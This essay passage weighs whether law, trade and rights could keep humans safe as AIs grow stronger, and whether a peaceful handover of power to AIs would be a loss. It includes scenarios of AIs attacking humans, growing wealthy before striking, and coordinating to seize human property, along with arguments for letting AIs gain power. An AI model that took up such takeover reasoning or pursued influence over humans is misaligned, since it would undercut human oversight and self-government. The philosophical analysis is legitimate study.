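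Even when both sides would gain more from trade than from war, each has to trust the other. Economists call this a stag hunt. Peace and war are both stable, because a player who expects an attack does better to attack too. If lasting trade is worth 6,000, an AI should choose it only if it thinks humans are at least as likely to trade as to attack. If trade is worth 10,000, a one in six chance that humans will trade is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting AIs rights before they become dangerous. Humans would then be giving up profits they could have taken by force, which would make their peaceful intentions more believable.

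Some evidence suggests that trade encourages peace between humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being major trading partners the year before. Also, none of these cases involved one side that was vastly more intelligent than the other.

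### What happens as AIs grow stronger

Another of Salib and Goldstein's examples shows why power matters. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and humans and AIs have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so each prefers any peaceful division that gives it more than that. Humans could hold up to 60 percent without giving AIs a reason to attack.

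If AIs had a 99 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 percent of resources, they could expect to end up with 98 percent of all resources by fighting. Humans could then safely hold only about 2 percent, unless AIs also gained from trading with them. On this reasoning, a shrinking human share might help prevent a war, because humans who insisted on keeping half of everything would be worth attacking. But AIs could become so strong that taking even a tiny human share would be worth more to them than peace.

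Salib and Goldstein admit that their result fails at that point, but they think such an AI would have to be close to omnipotent. That may be too optimistic, since the AI would only need to be much stronger than humans and have cheap machines for the work people do.

They also describe how AI rights could make things worse. In their scenario, a dangerous AI that humans could still defeat receives rights, grows rich in peace, and uses its wealth to become unbeatable before attacking. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would enforce their limits on AI self-improvement with penalties based on how much power the AI gained from a violation, even if it had harmed no one yet. They also suggest a system that could cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, which would hurt AIs much more than people. All these measures require humans to keep enough political power to enforce them.

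Humans might also start the war. A side that expects to grow weaker has reason to strike while it can still win. Salib and Goldstein think the profits from trade would outweigh this temptation, but people who watched their share fall every year might disagree.

### Would AIs fear being next?

Assadi's argument applies even if AIs have no use for human workers, because seizing one group's property would make every other owner fear being next, as in his example of Alaska.

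As evidence of what follows expropriation, Assadi points to Russia after the revolution, where the Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation and requisitioned food from peasants. He told Daniel Filan in an AXRP interview that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so expropriation caused only part of this collapse. The Russian economy also needed the work of the people the Bolsheviks expropriated, while AIs would have no such need for the people whose property they took.

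Filan suggested that AIs could agree to take property only from those who produce nothing, so any AI with a job would feel safe. Assadi replied that AIs would probably become obsolete too. He imagined weak, medium and strong AIs working in one economy. The weak ones may be useful now, but once better models replace them, they will have savings and no work, just like humans. They would therefore have reason to oppose a rule that lets the strong take property from those who produce nothing.

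Filan then supposed that the strongest AIs did 60 percent of the work and could never become obsolete. Assadi thought they would still hesitate, because the weaker AIs might strike or demand higher wages. Filan pointed out that the strongest could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs might destroy their computers first, and that small, cheap models might always be better suited to some jobs, in which case the victors would have to rebuild them.

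Assadi's reasoning is plausible for a world with many kinds of AI, in which each expects something better to replace it. It is less plausible if AIs can upgrade themselves indefinitely. Assadi asks why humans couldn't upgrade too, but Filan notes that engineers could design AIs to be easy to upgrade, whereas human brains didn't evolve to be.

### A rule that protects only AIs

Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book Hanson criticised, think AIs could respect one another's property and still take ours. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the book's online supplement, they point out that nobody who sees a farmer take a hen's eggs concludes that he will rob his neighbours. AIs might also be able to inspect one another's minds for signs of dishonesty, or work together to build a new AI that they all trusted. Humans couldn't take part in such deals, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy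 design from one that would cheat them.

Assadi doubts that AIs would choose a rule that gives property rights only to AIs. Most possible ways of dividing the world don't lead to war, and coalitions that mix humans with AIs seem to him as natural as a split between humans and AIs. He thinks such a split becomes more likely if humans deny AIs rights, since slave revolts have led to indiscriminate killings of free people. He also doubts that AIs could read one another's minds reliably, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves.

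As for the hen, Assadi thinks people don't trade with animals mainly because animals can't understand an offer. Humans can, even if AIs use business arrangements too complex for humans to understand. For example, an ice cream seller on a beach may not understand how Amazon works, but Amazon doesn't seize the ice cream. Filan replied that pigs understand not wanting to die, and people kill them anyway. Assadi answered that most people have never wondered whether later AIs will judge them by how they treat pigs, whereas AIs will know that stronger AIs are coming. Filan pointed out that even among people who work on AI risk, vegetarians are a minority.

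American history is a harder test for Assadi's argument. For about two centuries, the law protected white people's property while allowing them to own Black people, and slaveholders didn't conclude that they would be enslaved next. The Cherokee were closer to the position humans would be in, since they already had treaties with the United States, farms and a written constitution. The Supreme Court ruled in their favour against Georgia in 1832, but the government expelled them anyway, and thousands died. Assadi argues that this made other tribes less willing to negotiate and the later wars more costly. But white Americans remained confident that their own property was safe. A society can evidently remain stable while excluding one group if everyone can see who belongs to that group, and humans would be easy to tell apart from AIs.

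Assadi's worst case is Tasmania, where British settlers destroyed a society that had been isolated for about 12,000 years. He thinks AIs are most likely to seize everything if a powerful and clearly separate AI society suddenly confronts humans. If many kinds of AI gradually joined mixed organisations, it would be harder to agree on a rule that targeted only humans.

AIs that controlled the law could also take human property without singling anyone out. Suppose a family lives on land that AIs would rent for $1 million a year to house servers. A tax of half the rental value would cost the family $500,000 a year. Every owner would pay the same rate, so no AI would have reason to think its own property would be taken next. But owners could afford to stay only if they used their land as profitably as AIs would.

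Yudkowsky and Soares compare human rule over superintelligent AIs to a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They can't say when or how the humans would take over, but they are confident that the mice wouldn't stay in charge. This objection is strongest against a future in which humans still own most of the world. If humans owned 0.4 percent of all wealth, and AI wealth grew by 15 percent a year, AIs would gain as much from about ten days of ordinary growth as from taking everything humans owned. AIs would then have little to gain from theft, although humans would also have few resources to resist it.

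### The lone citizen and the chimpanzee

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett argues that clearly defined rights could make relations between humans and AIs stable and predictable. Elsewhere he supports this by comparing humanity to a single person today. If everyone else in your country decided to kill you and take your possessions, you couldn't stop them, but you probably don't worry about this because society maintains laws against murder and theft. He thinks law could protect humans in the same way from AIs that were collectively much stronger.

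One critic asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal mechanism that kept humans out of their habitat and, if not, why humans would succeed with superintelligent AIs.

Both comparisons leave out something important. A lone citizen is safe largely because the police, judges and voters are people with the same weaknesses, who want the same laws for themselves. Workers could vote to seize pensioners' savings, but they have parents and expect to grow old. AIs may not share any of these reasons. Chimpanzees never wrote laws or signed contracts, whereas humans would write the first laws that AIs lived under, and could design those AIs to care about them. That gives humans a much better start than chimpanzees had, but doesn't guarantee that later AIs would keep the laws.

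### Accepting a smaller share while rejecting extinction

Someone can accept a smaller share and reject extinction without contradiction if at least one step in the chain fails. Different steps would fail under different conditions.

- **From a smaller share to a loss of political power.** Humans would have to keep control of courts, police and taxes while owning very little. That would require strict limits on what AI wealth could buy, and officials who didn't depend on AIs to tell them what the law should be.
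- **From a loss of political power to a loss of legal protection.** Whoever controlled the law would need lasting reasons of their own to protect humans, such as profitable trade, fear of being next or concern for people's welfare.
- **From a loss of legal protection to absolute disempowerment.** Humans would need enough land, energy and means of defence to look after themselves, or AIs generous enough to provide for them without any legal duty.
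- **From absolute disempowerment to extinction.** Some communities would have to remain out of harm's way, in places where people could still breathe the air and grow food.

Someone can accept the early steps without thinking that extinction is likely. Suppose they give the four steps probabilities of 90, 50, 50 and 20 percent, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of reaching extinction this way is then 4.5 percent, which many people would still consider much too high for a policy meant to keep them safe.

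The protection also has to last. If the law had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, it would probably survive a human lifetime but have a 63 percent chance of failing within a thousand years. Humans who still had political power could repair it after a failure, but Barnett is willing to see them lose most of that power. His position therefore depends heavily on AIs continuing to have their own reasons to protect people.

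## If no one is harmed, is anything lost?

Suppose AIs do keep their own reasons to protect people, and the chain stops after its first steps. In three hundred years, every human has a good home, good doctors and plenty of free time. AIs own nearly everything, write the laws and are settling the galaxy, and they didn't kill, rob or deceive anyone to get there. People could agree on every fact about this world and still disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

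Some AI developers already expect something similar. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recalls someone at a big AI lab who could see no future other than permanent rule by a superintelligent AI. He didn't prefer it, but thought it much better than everyone dying. People in the field call this "handover", meaning that humanity survives but entrusts the direction of its future to AI. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that there was a "silent consensus" in the industry about such a future. He said people agree because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

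Barnett thinks a peaceful loss of human dominance could be good. He has in mind many AIs with legal rights rather than one AI in charge.

### Barnett's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The material a mind runs on makes no difference to its moral status.
2. Sophisticated AIs will be moral patients, with preferences of their own.
3. We let children grow up, take on the freedoms of adults and become powerful.
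4. So we should let sophisticated AIs do the same, as long as they act peacefully and lawfully.

The first premise is hard to deny. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu imagines discovering that half the people around us are made of silicon instead of carbon. Most of us probably wouldn't treat them any differently. But Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, points out that we would still think of them as human, because our everyday idea of a human being doesn't depend on chemistry or genes. Someone can therefore agree that silicon is no worse than carbon and still think it matters whether a being is human.

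The second premise is much less secure. Barnett's case for AI consciousness is suggestive at best, but his argument doesn't depend entirely on it. He doubts there is a real line between beings that feel and beings that don't, and he cares more about whether an AI has meaningful preferences. A reader who thought only feeling mattered asked whether corporations have moral worth too, since they consistently pursue profit. Barnett replied that a corporation's aims mostly reflect those of its shareholders, though he was open to the idea that a group could have its own mind.

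That reply still doesn't explain what makes a preference "meaningful". A chess program behaves as though it wants to win, yet nobody thinks we wrong it by closing the window mid-game. Barnett says animals and small children have meaningful preferences even though they can't make complex plans, so planning ability can't be what the chess program lacks. Many people would say it lacks feelings, which brings back the question he hoped to avoid.

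A mistake about whether AIs can feel would have very serious consequences. Suppose that only beings with feelings matter, and that AIs control 99 percent of all resources and, if they can feel, get as much well-being from them as people would. Someone who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that AIs can feel should then expect about 40 percent of the potential value of those resources to be lost.

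Critics also say that AIs might want worthless things, such as more digits of pi. Barnett expects them to have varied and complicated aims, perhaps more interesting than ours. He offers little evidence for this, though AIs that learn from human writing may well pick up some human interests. His argument may not depend on this prediction, because if satisfying preferences is what matters, an AI that longs for digits of pi and gets them is doing as well as a person who longs for children and has them.

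But engineers could build a trillion AIs whose only wish was for seven to be a prime number. All of them would be satisfied forever with almost no resources, and a preference utilitarian would have to count this as a great success unless something disqualified such wishes. Most people would want to disqualify them, and the obvious way is to say that some aims are worth more than others. That would make the critics' question about what AIs will want relevant again.

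### Is an AI like a child?

The third premise is stronger than it first seems. Nearly everyone who now holds power will be dead in ninety years, and people not yet born will have replaced them. Many of these successors' values would shock us. We don't call this the disempowerment of the living, and we would condemn parents who tried to prevent it by keeping their children helpless.

Barnett admits that we know far more about how children turn out than about how AIs will, so he would extend freedoms to AIs gradually. That addresses the practical difference between the two cases, but they also differ in other ways.

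Parents give up power because they grow old, and their children then get a turn. In a world run by AIs, people would go on having children, but neither those children nor their descendants would ever get a turn. When we compare humanity to an ageing parent, we overlook that a girl born in 2300 would be as young as any AI.

We also owe a child its freedom only once it exists. One of Barnett's readers suggested that people should avoid creating artificial minds with feelings at all, and the argument from childhood doesn't rule this out. At most, it is an argument about how to treat sophisticated AIs after somebody has built them. Barnett could reply that developers are going to build them anyway, but that prediction isn't a reason to welcome the result.

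Even if every premise were true, the argument wouldn't show that nothing is lost. A mother may be right to let her only son emigrate and still lose something when he goes. If AIs are entitled to seek influence, humans may have no right to stop them, but we could still ask what humans had given up.

### Lost potential

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, meaning the futures that remain open to us. Extinction destroys that potential, but so could a permanent bad arrangement that everyone survived. Ord says that ceding control to AI could easily be such a catastrophe without killing anyone, though with luck the outcome might be decent.

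If humans kept only the solar system, they would have one star out of at least a hundred billion in the Milky Way. They might live very well there and never miss the others, just as a child who leaves school at twelve may be happy without knowing what else she could have done. On Ord's view, their contentment wouldn't show that nothing had been lost.

Whether AIs in the rest of the galaxy would waste or fulfill our potential depends on who "we" are. Ord writes of trillions of years and heights of flourishing that lie ahead of us. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* argues in response that bodies that need oxygen, water and food will never reach other galaxies, and that human brains can only think and feel so much, so the beings who fulfilled most of this potential would have to be very different from us.

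Ord doesn't mean "humanity" to exclude moral agents we may give rise to. Nick Bostrom's older definition of existential risk is broader still, since it refers to intelligent life that originates on Earth. A flourishing AI civilisation might therefore count as humanity in Ord's sense or as intelligent life in Bostrom's. Ord does warn against mistakenly replacing ourselves with something worse, such as machines that can't feel. His account therefore gives us strong reason to check what AIs are like before they take over, but little reason to object if they turn out to be wonderful.

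### Governing ourselves

A different objection is that people should decide their own future even if someone else would decide it better. Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence, used a newspaper motto about preferring "self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity". This argument didn't require him to show that Ghanaians would run the country more efficiently than the British had.

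*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines people becoming "happy slaves" to an AI that relieves them of tiring decisions, including what to eat, whom to date and how to vote. The paper argues that citizens who have lost the ability to decide for themselves can't vote freely, so a country could keep holding elections but no longer be a democracy. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's related account of freedom, a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Humans who depended on the goodwill of far stronger AIs would be in the same position, however well the AIs behaved.

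A handover to AI would take away power that people have together, even though most of them have almost no say individually in how the world goes now. One voter in an electorate of 100 million will almost certainly never decide an election, and her life might be much the same if she became powerless tomorrow. But she can also persuade other people, join a party or stand for office, and with enough others she can remove a government.

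Some people would hand over control willingly. Teslo discusses the blogger Scott Alexander, who seems to favour building a godlike AI and, once we are sure it is aligned, telling it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo objects that it's unclear how anyone could be sure of its alignment, or when most of humanity would have consented. A referendum might answer the second objection for the people who voted, but it would bind every later generation to a decision they couldn't undo. John Stuart Mill thought nobody could freely sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all future use of it. The case against giving up later generations' freedom is stronger, because they would have had no say.

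Human replacement may happen without a referendum and without anyone choosing the final result. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that decisions to rely on AI could each be reasonable but together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change course.

It's also unclear what the alternative to handover is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, says that most AI companies and their leaders know handover is unwanted but have no better plan. The only alternative he knows of that isn't as bad or worse is not building superintelligent AI. Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, is more hopeful that people can keep control of their institutions. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has publicly rejected handover, but Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks readers could reasonably infer otherwise from Amodei's own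 writing.

Legal coexistence complicates this objection. If AIs are fellow citizens, society as a whole still governs itself when they outvote humans, just as Britain does when Welsh voters lose an election. The important question is then whether humans ever win. Catholics in Northern Ireland could vote for its parliament from 1921 to 1972, but a party that hardly any of them supported won every time. They had good reason to feel they were living under somebody else's government.

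### Taking humanity's side

According to Vox, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for not wanting digital minds to take over. The British philosopher Bernard Williams had already defended a similar attitude in his essay "The Human Prejudice".

As Grau explains it, Williams denies that anything is important from the point of view of the universe. Human beings don't need to matter more to the universe than other creatures do, because it's enough that they "matter more to us". His opponents say we should care instead about qualities such as reason or the ability to feel, whoever has them. Williams asks why those qualities and not others. If his opponents answer that we care about them, the same is true of human beings. If they say instead that those qualities are simply better, they are imagining a universe that is "cheering on" creatures like us.

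Williams then imagines aliens who are wiser and better than we are, and who conclude that the world would improve if they painlessly removed our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. He thinks we could reasonably resist out of loyalty to our species, much as a small nation might resist absorption by a larger one. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes the question Williams thinks would remain if aliens attacked: "Which side are you on?" It also suggests that a truly moral alien species would leave humans alone. If so, AIs as good as successionists hope for might decline to rule us.

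Savulescu replies that racists could defend themselves in the same way, by saying that their race matters more to them. Williams sees a difference, because oppressed human groups eventually "speak for themselves" and demand reasons for their treatment, whereas other animals never will. This distinction may work for pigs, but it fails for AIs because they can already argue fluently, and a superintelligent one could ask for a justification and rebut the answer. The comparison with racism is therefore much more troubling for people who want to exclude AIs than it was for Williams.

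He also attacks Barnett's assumption that we should judge from an impartial standpoint. He says an observer who really took on all the suffering in the world would find it unbearable and want to destroy the planet. Savulescu and the philosopher Peter Singer object that such an observer would feel the world's happiness too. Grau answers that no sane person could bear that much suffering, whatever pleasures came with it. This seems to be a point about psychology. Barnett can count other beings' interests without feeling them all, just as a doctor can allocate beds without sharing every patient's pain.

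The teaching outline *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* raises a simpler objection. People who think that humans are no more important than other beings are also judging from a human point of view, so they don't need a cosmic one either. Williams may have shown that we are allowed to side with humanity, but he hasn't shown that Barnett is mistaken not to.

Samuel's version of the argument is that value is "always value to someone", and that humans are valuable to humans. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks we should make way for AI for the universe's sake. But if AIs are moral patients, they are also "someone", and their civilisation would be valuable to them.

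Partiality has limits. A father may spend his savings on his own daughter's education, but he may not steal from the neighbours to pay for it. By the same standard, people might favour human candidates, decline to build their own successors, or bargain hard for a human veto. If AIs can be wronged at all, confiscating what they had honestly earned would be much harder to defend. Grau leaves open how much being human should count, and allows that some non-humans might deserve equal or higher status.

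### Keeping what already exists

The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen, a lifelong socialist, defended a kind of conservatism in his essay "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011). He thought we have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even if we could replace it with something somewhat better. A gallery that destroyed a good painting to make room for a slightly finer one would be treating paintings as mere containers of value. He also wrote about an eraser he had used since he became a lecturer. A new one would have worked better, but he would have hated to lose the one he had.

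People can resist replacement for this reason without believing that humans are best, just as someone who loves an old woodland can admit that a forester could design a better one. This reason counts directly against Shiller's defence of extinction, which considers only how much well-being the available resources could produce.

However, Cohen's principle requires less than many critics of AI want. It supports keeping Welsh, Noh theatre and village weddings alive, but it doesn't require that they dominate the galaxy. Cohen also didn't want to conserve injustice, so if human rule over AIs were unjust, its age wouldn't justify keeping it. And once valuable AIs exist, the same principle gives us a reason to keep them, so it gives companies a reason not to delete each model when a better one is ready.

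### What each view would count as a loss

The table applies these four grounds to the five kinds of replacement, assuming that every human who is alive lives well.

| | Lost potential | Self-government | Partiality to humanity | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological extinction | A loss, unless worthy AIs carry on | A loss, unless people freely chose it | A loss | A loss |
| Loss of political power | A loss if it is permanent and AIs rule badly | A loss | A loss, though fairness to AIs may outweigh it | A loss only if human self-rule is itself worth conserving |
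| Shrinking share of resources | Depends on what AIs do with the rest | No loss while humans control the law | A small loss if people have plenty | No loss |
| Demographic minority status | No loss | A loss only if AIs can always outvote humans | No loss in itself | No loss |
| Cultural displacement | Depends on what AI culture is worth | No loss if people freely preferred AI culture | A loss | A loss where human traditions die out |

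None of the four grounds makes minority status bad in itself. A person who cares only about self-government should be content with humans holding 0.4 percent of the world's wealth if they still control the law, but not with their holding 90 percent under laws they can't change. Someone who follows Cohen might be reassured by a wise AI government that kept every human language alive, and horrified by a human government that let those languages die.

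Bales's divided galaxy, in which humans govern most of Earth and AIs have the rest of the Milky Way, separates the views most sharply. Humans there rule themselves and can keep their traditions, so almost nothing is lost on the self-government and conservation views. On the partiality view, some people might want humans to have somewhat more of the galaxy. If humanity's potential means what humans themselves could have done, nearly all of it is lost. If it includes what our creations do, we would need to know whether the AIs enjoy their lives to judge how much is lost.
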